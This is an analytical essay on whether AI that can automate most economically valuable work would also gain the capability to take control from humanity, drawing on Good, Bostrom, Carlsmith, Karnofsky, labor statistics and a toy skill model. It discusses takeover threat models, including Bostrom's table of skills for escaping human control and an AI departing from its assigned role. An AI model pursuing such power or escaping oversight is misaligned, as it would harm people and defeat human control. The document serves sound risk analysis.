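# Does AI that can do most jobs have the ability to take over?

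## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI able to do most economically valuable work could also take control from humanity, because AI research, hacking and strategic planning are kinds of work. An AI that did these jobs well could build better AI, break into the computers that banks, power grids and armies depend on, and plan how to use what it had gained. The argument is about ability and does not depend on whether an AI would want to take over, which is a separate question with its own large literature.

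Two terms keep the claim precise. Takeover capability is the ability of an AI, or of many AIs acting together, to take control from humanity against resistance, whether or not they would ever try. Broad labor automation is the condition in which AI can do most economically valuable work, whether or not employers have adopted it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI will be able to do most economically valuable work.
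2. AI research, hacking and strategic planning are economically valuable work.
3. An AI that can do most such work can do these three jobs too.
4. An AI that can do these three jobs, or many copies of it, could take control from humanity.

So broad labor automation would bring takeover capability with it.

Different evidence bears on each premise. Evidence on premise 1 comes from forecasts and from trials in which AI systems attempt real paid projects. Logic and labor statistics mostly establish premise 2. Firms clearly hire AI researchers and people who break into computer systems, though it is less obvious that "strategic planning" is a job in the same sense. Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The evidence on it includes theories of how AI systems acquire skills, correlations between scores on different tests, and direct measurements of how well AI does research, hacking and ordinary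 office work. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle premise 4, so the material on it is mostly argument about what a takeover would require.

Premise 3 is usually paired with the joint-arrival premise, that an AI competent at most work will become competent at AI research, hacking and strategic planning at about the same time. The opposing view is that AI has a jagged profile, meaning that its strengths and weaknesses are far more uneven than a person's. Someone who can argue a case in court can nearly always also book a train and notice that a client is upset. The same expectation can fail badly for machines, as it does for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a genuine planner but points out that its model of the world covers only the Go board.

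Much of the evidence about such profiles comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but a high score shows skill only at those tasks under those conditions, and real work is seldom so clearly defined. Tests that come closer to real work usually involve an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. An agent might run programs, read the results, send messages and change its plan when something fails, whereas a plain chatbot would answer one question and stop.

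### Three readings of "most work"

How much premise 1 asserts depends on what "most work" covers. The phrase comes from the Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted this definition in April 2018, when the Charter was new. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes AI of this kind as the stated goal of the major AI companies. On this most-work reading, AI has to do the larger part of human work, measured by economic value, and may be very bad at the rest.

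The Charter does not explain how to check whether an AI meets its definition. It leaves open whether AI must beat the average worker or the best one, and how to weigh a surgeon's hour against a cleaner's. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described a disagreement about this. The writer Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and many others who work on AI risk disagreed. Premise 1 needs to be more precise, because even people who follow the field closely disagree about whether it is already true. OpenAI's more recent statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

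A stricter version is the remote-work reading. Karnofsky (2022), in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines a system without a body that can do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". This boundary is clearer because it doesn't depend on how large a share of jobs counts as "most", but it leaves out plumbing, nursing and every other job that requires physical work.

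The all-work reading includes those jobs. As a precise threshold, Carlsmith favors the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI that could do all keyboard work but no manual work would fall well short of that. The TIME essay predicts that AI will reach office work first and manual work later, as robotics advances. If that happens, AI will meet the remote-work reading before the all-work reading.

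Which premise is harder to defend depends on the reading. If AI can do everything a person can do from a computer, then it can do AI research and hacking more or less by definition, so premise 3 needs almost no further support. But premise 1 becomes a much bolder prediction, and so more open to doubt. If AI can do only most work, premise 1 is easier to believe, but the dangerous jobs might be among those AI can't do. The argument goes wrong when a writer uses the most-work reading to make premise 1 plausible and then a stricter reading to support premise 3.

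The research group Epoch AI, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, argues that once AI can do the whole of a researcher's job, automating most other jobs will also be feasible. Premise 3 is the reverse inference, from most other jobs to research. Epoch AI also thinks research jobs are much harder to automate than they look, since they depend on more than reasoning. Someone could accept both of Epoch AI's claims and still expect AI to do most of the economy's work before it could do research unaided.

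### Earlier versions

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the pattern of reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then noted that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities" (reprinted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). The machine could therefore design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

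Premises 2 and 3 both reason that a dangerous activity is among those the machine can already do. This reasoning is valid in Good's version, because a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities surpasses them at any particular one, including machine design. With "most" in place of "all", the conclusion follows only with an added claim about which skills occur together. Good's conclusion was also narrower than the modern one. It concerned machines improving machines, and a further step is needed to get from there to control over people.

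Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came at the matter from the other end and asked which skills would be most useful to an AI that wanted control of the world. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 8*, summarizes the six "cognitive superpowers" on Bostrom's list:

| Superpower | What an AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | improving its own intelligence |
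| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom's list of superpowers includes AI research, hacking and strategic planning under slightly different names, but a superpower requires far more skill than a job does. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, and an AI that hacks as well as a good professional is nowhere near that. Bostrom also allowed that AIs might have very different skill profiles, and suggested that an AI could use some narrow skills to develop others. For example, an AI strong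 at AI research might build its own social skills. If that is right, an AI that starts with only one of the dangerous skills could use it to gain the rest.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, argues that he uses three different conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. This criticism applies at least as well to the argument from jobs, which moves from an AI that can do most tasks to one that is a formidable planner. Only premise 3 connects these two conceptions.

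Carlsmith's argument does not have to infer power from the ability to do most jobs, because it defines "advanced capabilities" by the power they confer. An AI has them if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". The examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. An AI can meet this definition without being able to do other work, such as payroll, and Carlsmith says explicitly that neither AGI nor superintelligence is required. Carlsmith also requires that the AI make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that this model represent reasonably well what would follow from gaining or losing power, for example what would happen if people tried to switch the AI off.

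Under Carlsmith's definition, AI's progress in ordinary work is not a direct measure of how dangerous it is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares its premises with Carlsmith's and states the capability condition more loosely, as the ability to do "many important tasks" at or above human level. The review acknowledges that its claims are not identical to Carlsmith's, but a reader who sees only the looser version could take a long list of automated jobs as evidence for the stricter one, which is the inference in dispute. Carlsmith also did not think that meeting the stricter condition would guarantee danger. The definition deliberately includes some systems that might not be very threatening, and Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

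Bostrom's scenario relies on an AI vastly more capable than people. Karnofsky added to premise 4 by arguing that AIs with roughly human skills would be dangerous too, because their owners could run enormous numbers of copies, which could come to rival humanity in population and resources. In a later survey of the philosophical literature, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call these two routes "supercapability" and "supernumerosity". They also describe a third route that requires neither, in which people might hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army gives AI control of its drones. They agree with Carlsmith that AI would need skill at the tasks that help in gaining power, not a unified general intelligence.

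The route through supercapability assumes that more intelligence means more power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis challenges this assumption in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. Davis points out that a much larger growth in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect on power. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. The objection is weaker against Karnofsky's version, which assumes that the AIs have only human-like skills and relies on how many of them there are.

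### Losing control slowly or suddenly

The argument matters partly because it would affect a different account of how people might lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which human influence declines without a coup or a coordinated attempt by AIs to take power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, these systems have always needed human labor and thought, so they have had to keep people able and willing to take part.

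AI removes the second reason and then weakens the first. Firms that hand decisions to AI outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose wages it no longer needs to tax. Companies that have grown rich by replacing workers use the money to shape law and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

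By the late stages of this process, according to Kulveit and colleagues, AI is the more competitive choice in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making. That is much closer to the all-work reading than to the most-work reading, and it would be odd if research, hacking and strategy were among the few exceptions. So if premise 4 is also true, the AIs in this scenario could take over suddenly. The scenario was meant to work without AIs seeking power, but the decline would stay gradual only as long as AIs that could seize power did not try to.

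*Gradual Disempowerment* does not go far into how its scenario relates to takeover risk. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors conceded that this relationship "isn't very fleshed-out", and said that part of the interest of gradual disempowerment was that it might make a takeover more likely. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, argues that the scenario is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned, meaning that its aims depart from what people want, but not egregiously so. With egregious misalignment, the notes argue, the threat is again AI that seeks power.

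The same notes show why the order of events matters. People can watch a slow loss of influence happen, learn how it works and respond along the way, perhaps with AI's help, but the danger of a takeover may become apparent only when it is too late to act. If the joint-arrival premise is true, AI becomes able to seize control during the same years that it comes to do most jobs, and society would face both problems at once. If AI becomes good at AI research, hacking and strategy late, there will be a period in which it does most of the work and people can still overrule it. If it becomes good at them early, it could be able to take over while most people still have jobs that it cannot do.

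## Does "most work" include AI research, hacking and strategy?

The order in which these abilities arrive depends on premise 3, the step from "AI can do most work" to "AI can do AI research, hacking and strategic planning". Part of that step is purely logical, and whether that part holds depends on how much work "most" covers.

Under the all-work reading, the step is valid, as it was in Good's version, but only because the premise already contains the conclusion. Showing that AI can do every job would include showing that it can do AI research, hacking and strategy. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be a good researcher will doubt the premise for the same reason.

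The all-work reading also sets only a latest date for when AI will have the dangerous skills, not an earliest one. AI meets this reading when it masters the last job, which might be one that is no help in a takeover, such as roofing or childcare. It may have mastered AI research, hacking and strategy decades earlier, so anyone who waits for full automation before starting to worry could wait far too long. The remote-work reading excludes roofing but has the same weakness, because a single desk job that is hard to automate would be enough to delay it.

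If "most work" means more than half of all work by value, an AI could do most work and still be unable to do AI research, hacking or strategy, as long as those jobs together are worth less than half of the total. In the eighteenth century most people worked on the land. Machines have since taken over most of that work, and nobody had to build a machine that could do research.

### How small the three jobs are

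US labor statistics show how much work "most" can leave out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of jobs and the mean wage in about 830 occupations as of May 2025. The closest matches to AI research, hacking and strategy are computer and information research scientists, information security analysts and top executives. Multiplying each group's jobs by its mean wage, then dividing by the national wage bill of about $10.8 trillion, gives its share of US wages.

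| Occupation | Jobs | Mean annual wage | Share of jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Top executives | 3,720,520 | $142,120 | 2.39% | 4.87% |
| These groups together | 3,948,370 | $141,770 | 2.54% | 5.16% |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | 100% | 100% |

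An AI could therefore do almost 95% of American work, measured by pay, and be useless at all three jobs. It would have to do more than about 99.95% of the work before that share alone guaranteed that it could do the research scientists' job. The shares are slightly rough because most of the annual wages assume a full-time year. This overstates total pay in occupations with many part-time workers and probably makes the three groups look a little smaller than they are.

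Most of the 5.2% comes from top executives, few of whom are strategists in the relevant sense. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* includes chief executives, legislators, and general and operations managers in this group. General and operations managers hold 94% of the group's jobs, and many of them run a single store or plant. If only chief executives count as strategists, AI research, hacking and strategy together make up 0.28% of jobs and 0.79% of wages.

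Job titles are a poor guide to who does this work, however, because the statistics often list AI researchers under other occupations. US employers must give an official occupation code when they apply to hire foreign workers on H-1B visas. NFAP's *AI and H 1B Visas* (2026), a brief on immigration policy, tabulates these codes for Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, 59.7% of their applications for new employment were for software developers and 6.0% were for computer and information research scientists. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists 63 filings for fiscal 2026, including 23 for software developers, 8 for data scientists and only 3 for research scientists. Many of those developers surely write ordinary software, but it is hard to believe that only 3 in 63 of the people OpenAI sponsors work on AI research.

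A better count has to be based on what people do. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, trained a classifier to recognize AI development from the duties in job postings. They estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, roughly 14 times the official number of research scientists. The most common titles among them are data scientist and data engineer. The group is only about 0.3% of employment, even though it includes people who build applications on existing models, which is not research. An older method from the same research center counted whole occupations and gives nearly 28 million.

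The statistics also don't count hackers separately. Information security analysts mostly defend systems, while penetration testers carry out simulated attacks to find weaknesses. The *Penetration Testers* entry in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, puts them under "Computer Occupations, All Other", a catch-all category of 435,370 jobs. No payroll survey covers criminal hackers, and this one also leaves out the self-employed and military occupations. It therefore omits military hackers and the military planners whose work may be closest to what a takeover would need.

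An AI could do most work without being able to do AI research, hacking or strategy, even on a deliberately generous count of those jobs. Suppose we count every manager in the country as a strategist, every software developer as an AI researcher, and everyone in the catch-all category as a hacker. Together with the research scientists and the security analysts, they earn about 18% of wages. The armed forces are too small to bring that anywhere near half.

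All these shares use wages from a time when people still do most of the work. If AI did nearly everything cheaply, spending would probably shift toward the few things only people could do. Research, hacking and strategy might then make up most of the work that still commanded a high price. In that case, an AI that could not do them would no longer do "most economically valuable work" at the new prices. A defender of premise 3 could close the gap by using the new prices, but premise 1 would then be close to the all-work reading and would have the same problems.

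### Settling for probability

The defender might instead claim only that an AI able to do most work can *probably* do AI research, hacking and strategy. If an AI can do 90% of jobs, and a forecaster has no reason to think hacking is different from the rest, then 90% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it can hack. The chance that it can do all three is lower, about 73% (0.9³) if its failures are spread independently and at random across jobs. For an AI that can do 60% of jobs, the same calculation gives about 22%.

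But failures are unlikely to be random, because whatever makes one job hard for AI probably makes similar jobs hard too. And these three seem unlike most work. Research scientists earn 2.2 times the average wage and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, typically need at least a master's degree. Eight of the ten largest occupations pay less than average. Fast food and counter workers earn $32,150 a year, and customer service representatives, the best paid of the eight, earn $46,590. But pay and schooling reflect what is scarce or difficult among people, and jobs that are easier for people can be harder for AI. The largest occupation, home health and personal care aide, has 4.3 million jobs and is badly paid, but much of the work is physical help that is hard for a machine to give.

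A toy model separates the two things that premise 3 needs. It is an illustration with invented numbers and estimates nothing about real systems. Let an AI's skill at a job be

skill = λg + √(1 − λ²) s

Here g is the AI's general ability. The term s is a strength or weakness specific to the job, drawn at random from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the job depends on general ability. The AI can do the job if its skill is at least the job's difficulty, b. The chance of this is Φ((λg − b)/√(1 − λ²)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x.

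Suppose that ordinary jobs depend heavily on general ability (λ = 0.95) and are fairly easy (b = 0.5). For an AI with g = 1, the expression in brackets is 0.45/0.312, or 1.44, and Φ(1.44) is about 0.93. The AI can do about 93% of ordinary jobs, so it satisfies premise 1 with room to spare. How it fares at AI research, hacking and strategy depends on the values of λ and b for those jobs:

| The three jobs, compared with ordinary work | Chance of one particular skill | Chance of all three | Chance of at least one | g needed for a 0.93 chance of one particular skill |
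|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same link, same difficulty (λ = 0.95, b = 0.5) | 0.93 | 0.79 | over 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Weaker link, same difficulty (λ = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| Same link, harder (λ = 0.95, b = 1.5) | 0.04 | under 0.001 | 0.11 | 2.1 |
| Weaker link, harder (λ = 0.5, b = 1.5) | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 5.5 |

Premise 3 is likely to hold only in the top row. A weaker link to general ability cuts the chance of all three skills from 0.79 to 0.13. Greater difficulty lowers it even more, although the jobs depend on general ability as much as before. So the argument needs the three jobs to be linked to most work and no harder than it. Evidence that AI skills go together, such as correlations between test scores, helps estimate the strength of the link (λ) but not the difficulty of the jobs (b).

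When the jobs are hard, weakening the link between each skill and the AI's general level raises the chance that the AI has a given dangerous skill from 0.04 to 0.12. A tight link keeps every skill close to the general level, which in this case is below the bar. A weaker link produces a jagged profile, in which an occasional skill can exceed the bar. The chance of at least one dangerous skill therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.33. If Bostrom is right that an AI could use one strong skill to acquire others, one might be enough to give it the ability to take over.

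The last column matters for the joint-arrival premise because g presumably rises over time. Ordinary jobs come within reach when g is 1, and hard jobs with a tight link when g is about 2.1. That rise could take months or decades, depending on how fast g is increasing. Joint arrival could therefore be roughly true even if the three jobs are harder than most, as long as g rises quickly and the link is tight. If the link is weak, g has to rise much further.

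The model also treats the job-specific strengths as independent, which is probably wrong. AI research and hacking both involve a lot of programming, so an AI that is unusually good at one is likely to be unusually good at the other. If all three jobs depended on a single shared strength, the chance of all three would be 0.50 in the second row instead of 0.13.

### Average workers and the best ones

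The difficulty b can also stand for how well the AI has to do a job. Carlsmith notes that "human-level" AI might mean AI that can do what an average human can do, what the best human can do, or what any human can do. Premise 1 is easiest to believe at the average level, since an employer can replace a typical bookkeeper with an AI that is only as good. Premise 4 seems to require a higher level, because an AI attempting a takeover would have opponents. With average hacking skill, it would face some of the best defenders in the world, and with average strategic skill, it would face governments and their armed forces.

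This is why Carlsmith's definition requires AI that outperforms the best humans at the tasks that confer power. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky sets a lower bar, but one still above the average worker. The AIs in that scenario might have skills "comparable to those of unusually highly paid humans", such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. Karnofsky assumes this level of skill and does not derive it from the ability to do most jobs. An argument that starts with AI as good as the typical employee and ends with AI as good as Carlsmith or Karnofsky requires has raised b between its premise and its conclusion. In the toy model, raising b from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the chance that the AI has a single closely linked skill from 0.93 to 0.04.

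The gap may be smaller than it looks. The average research scientist is far better at research than the average person, so an AI that matched the average member of each occupation would have to be very good at some things. Some tests also use a higher standard than the average worker. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of paid office work, compared AI output with the work of professionals who had at least four years' experience, and an average of 14. An AI that matched those professionals across most occupations would be better evidence for premise 3 than one that matched new hires.

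### Tasks and whole jobs

*GDPval* also shows that an AI's success at tasks can be weak evidence that it could do the whole job. The 1,320 tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and each request supplies the full context, which people often have to find out for themselves in real work. The AI can't ask questions or revise its work after feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that involves extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, and they found that AI did worse when the request gave less context.

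Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations by taking nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selecting the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of the national wage bill, so even a perfect score would not by itself establish premise 1 on the most-work reading. It would be even weaker evidence for premise 3, because the selection favors occupations with large total wages, and software developers as a group earn more than forty times as much as research scientists.

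Doing a whole job is harder than doing any one of its tasks, because the job requires all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every job consists of 20 kinds of task and that an AI has an independent 95% chance of being able to do each kind. It could then do 95% of the tasks in the economy but only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the jobs.

If AI can't do a particular task, that is an inconvenience for an employer, who can have a person do it. It would matter more in a takeover, because that person could notice what was happening and refuse to help. Carlsmith's condition allows the AI to consist of many smaller systems working together, but requires them to automate the power-conferring tasks almost completely.

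Jobs also include tasks that a takeover would not require. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for penetration testers. One is developing infiltration tests that exploit device vulnerabilities, which is a dangerous skill. Others are writing audit reports, preparing presentations, updating corporate policies and checking whether servers are safe from vandalism and natural disasters. An AI that was very bad at half of the 22 tasks would make a poor employee but might still be very good at breaking into computers, so it could acquire the dangerous skill well before it could do the job.

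## Why skills might arrive together or separately

The toy model assumed a value for λ, the strength of the link between each job and an AI's general ability. The real value depends on how AI systems acquire skills. If a single learning process produces nearly all of them, skill at AI research, hacking and strategy should arrive at about the same time as skill at ordinary work. If developers have to teach each skill separately, the order will depend on which skills they choose to teach and how hard each one is to teach.

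### One model trained on nearly everything

The leading AI systems are built on large language models, which learn in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, including court judgments, nursing textbooks and computer programs. People write about almost every occupation, so pretraining gives a single model some of the knowledge behind nearly all of them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

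Training a model on one kind of task can also improve it at tasks it was never trained on, an effect known as transfer. Some of the clearest evidence comes from hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises, but Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access.

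So a company can produce one of the dangerous skills without aiming for it. But that skill, hacking, is closely related to programming. Finding a flaw in a program mostly takes careful reading, which practice at writing code helps with and practice at bookkeeping might not. The pretraining text must also have contained a lot about computer security. The case is good evidence that hacking skill arrives with programming skill, but much weaker evidence that skill at strategy arrives with either.

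A model that does well in forty occupations may be drawing on one underlying ability, or its developer may have trained it on forty kinds of work. Epoch AI calls the first possibility the "deep" world and the second the "contingent" world. The way to tell them apart is to test the model on a job it wasn't trained for.

### What long jobs have in common

Most long jobs, whatever their subject, require making a plan, noticing when something has gone wrong, and learning on the job. An AI that improved at these skills would improve at research, hacking and strategy, as well as at other long jobs.

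Improving a single skill, such as repairing mistakes, can let an AI finish much longer jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes a mistake at 1% of the steps in a job, and that any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the job. If it repairs none, it has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. If it learns to notice and repair nine in ten, only 0.1% of steps ruin the job, and it has an even chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. If it repairs mistakes equally well in every kind of job, it becomes able to do longer jobs of every kind at the same time.

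Having every component skill may not be enough to do a task, though. *Hurtling through 2026*, an essay about the progress of AI, gives the example of organizing a birthday party for a child and about 20 guests. Someone has to find a date, write the invitation, keep track of replies, and order food, cake and decorations while respecting a budget and dietary restrictions. AI seems to have every skill this requires, yet the essay reports no sign of AI doing it. Perhaps an AI has organized such a party and nobody has written about it. But if AI has all the skills and still can't organize the party, arguments from shared components are weaker than they seem.

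In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a different reason to expect skills to arrive together. He distinguished two ways an AI might become able to do a job. In the task-based approach, developers train it on that job, as they did with the programs that mastered Go or StarCraft through enormous amounts of practice. Ngo compared this to electricity, a very general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. In the generalization-based approach, an AI learns from other tasks and then does the new job with little or no training on it. Humans largely work this way, since evolution never selected anyone for skill at running a company or doing physics.

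Ngo's example was the job of a chief executive. The job draws on many skills, its decisions take years to play out, and there have been far too few chief executives to provide enough data to train an AI on it directly. An AI could learn it only by generalizing from other work. Military and political strategy have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

Ngo's distinction supports the joint-arrival premise less than it might seem to. An AI that generalized well enough to run a company would probably generalize to strategy too, and perhaps to most other jobs. But developers don't need such an AI to automate jobs with plenty of data. Customer service produces millions of recorded conversations a day, so the task-based approach may be enough there. AI could then automate a large share of the economy one job at a time before it generalized well enough to be good at strategy.

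### General intelligence as a switch

A more radical view is that general intelligence is a distinct property, which a system either has or lacks. Thane Ruthenis defended it in 2023 in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, partly by analogy with Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A system that falls just short of this doesn't become Turing-complete by growing larger. Ruthenis thinks minds have a similar threshold and that humans are past it, because we can form new abstractions about anything we meet, from particles to markets, and reason with them. On this view there can be no "genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer", because both skills draw on the same general ability.

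Ruthenis doesn't expect the effects to be immediate. At first, the general part of the system might have little computing power, and older habits might often override it. Similarly, modern humans were hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilizations.

This view suggests that skills would arrive together, but in a different way from the one the argument needs. Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 lacked the property and relied on a huge stock of ready-made abstractions. For example, a model can do a sum even if a variable's name is a meaningless string of letters, because it already has a procedure for variables. If such a stock is large enough for most office jobs, AI could do most work before it gains the property. The skills needed for research and strategy, which require inventing new abstractions, would arrive together later.

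One weakness of the analogy between general intelligence and Turing-completeness is that Turing-completeness is a very low threshold. Some extremely simple systems meet it, and meeting it doesn't give a computer any useful programs. If general intelligence is like that, AI may have crossed the threshold long ago without gaining much. The view that general intelligence is such a threshold is also hard to test, because if it is right, a system with weak general intelligence will look almost exactly like a system without it.

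Ruthenis also predicted that AI without the property would be no help in automating research, which is easier to check. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described trying to automate research in early 2026, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering). Greenblatt got AI agents to complete sizable pieces of fairly straightforward safety research, each of which might have taken a person between a day and a few weeks, but the agents' judgment was often poor. So either useful research doesn't require the property, or having the property doesn't bring every skill up to the same level.

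### AI that repairs its own weak spots

Even if none of these mechanisms is strong, an AI that could do AI research might close the gaps itself. It could find where it fails, build training tasks for the missing skill, run the training and test the result. If this worked, its skills would stay uneven only until the training was done. Bostrom suggested that an AI might use one strong skill to develop others, and AI research is the skill best suited to this. Such an AI might also discover methods for learning from far fewer examples, which would let it learn jobs like the chief executive's.

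The skills are more likely to arrive together if AI learns to do AI research early, because it could then gain the remaining skills quickly, including many that ordinary jobs need. If research is among the last skills to arrive, AI will already have done most work for years without it.

Repairing a weak skill also requires a way to tell whether the repair worked. Greenblatt is unsure how well AI will be able to build the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, because their quality is hard to check. This matters most for the skills an AI lacks. To write exercises that teach strategy, an AI has to recognize good strategic answers, and an AI with poor strategic judgment may not be able to. It could learn from real-world outcomes instead, but wars and political campaigns can't be sped up to produce training data.

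### Many specialized services

In a book-length report of January 2019, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each built for a kind of task, which together could do almost anything. In this picture, skills have no particular reason to arrive together. The collection would work like a human organization. A chemical company, for example, can do things that no single employee can, because its chemists, accountants and lawyers know different things and someone coordinates them.

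If AI had developed this way, the economy could be full of translation and accounting services long before anybody built a hacking service. But Drexler's collection also included a service for developing new services. Anyone with access to it could fill a gap on request, so the collection could repair its own gaps without any one AI having to improve itself.

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single general technology was translating, writing code and answering medical questions. He concluded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that broad systems would be more complex to build than collections of narrow ones. Companies still specialize,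 but they do it by adapting general models to particular tasks with further training and instructions.

A product may do only a few tasks even though the model it runs on can do many. A bank's customer service assistant might refuse to discuss anything except overdrafts and still run on a model that can find flaws in the bank's software. Takeover capability depends on what the underlying model can do, because someone could give it other instructions or the AI might not keep to its role.

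Another of Drexler's points, that the ability to learn is different from competence, has lasted better. He complains that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse the two. A gifted graduate who has never studied computer networks can't break into one, but might be able to after six months of study. Similarly, an AI could be general in the sense that it can learn any job, yet be competent only at the jobs it has learned. This distinction weakens the argument from a switch and makes premise 3 ambiguous. "Can do AI research" could mean that an AI can do it now or that it could learn to, and how much the difference matters depends on how fast it learns.

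### Skills that come easily to machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why jobs that are easy for people can be hard for AI. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals extremely good at seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are probably not very good at it and find it impressive only because it takes them so much effort.

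This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that AI research and hacking will arrive before much ordinary work, because both involve long chains of explicit reasoning about symbols and no manual work. In the toy model's terms, b could be lower for these jobs than for home care or roofing, even though they pay more. Strategy is harder to place. Comparing the costs of two plans is abstract reasoning, but guessing when an ally will change sides is a social skill that our ancestors practiced for a very long time.

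The paradox is only a rule of thumb, and it may partly reflect which examples people remember. Machines and people are both good at recognizing a doorbell and both bad at forecasting revolutions, but these cases are easy to forget because they surprise nobody. Language models have also become fluent at casual conversation, which is easy for people but was hard for computers for decades.

Developers' choices also affect the order. Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks, and companies will build them first for skills they can sell or use themselves. AI companies employ many programmers and researchers, so they have a strong reason to train AI to program and help with research. They have less reason to train it for jobs that few customers would pay for. AI is therefore likely to learn AI research earlier than other jobs of similar difficulty. Companies could also choose not to train a dangerous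 skill, but Mythos Preview shows that AI may acquire the skill anyway.

### Work that is easy to check

Greenblatt (2026) attributes much of the unevenness in AI's skills to how easily someone can check the work, because easy checking helps AI. Software is the best example, since a programmer can often write automatic tests that show within seconds whether the code does what it should.

Automatic checking helps during training, because developers can have a model try a task thousands of times, score every attempt and reward the successes. They can also use the scores to choose between training methods. Once the model is working, automatic checking lets it write its own tests, try something, see what fails and try again. A bad decision wastes time but seldom wrecks the project, and having several AIs write tests separately reduces the risk that a mistake in the tests will spoil the result.

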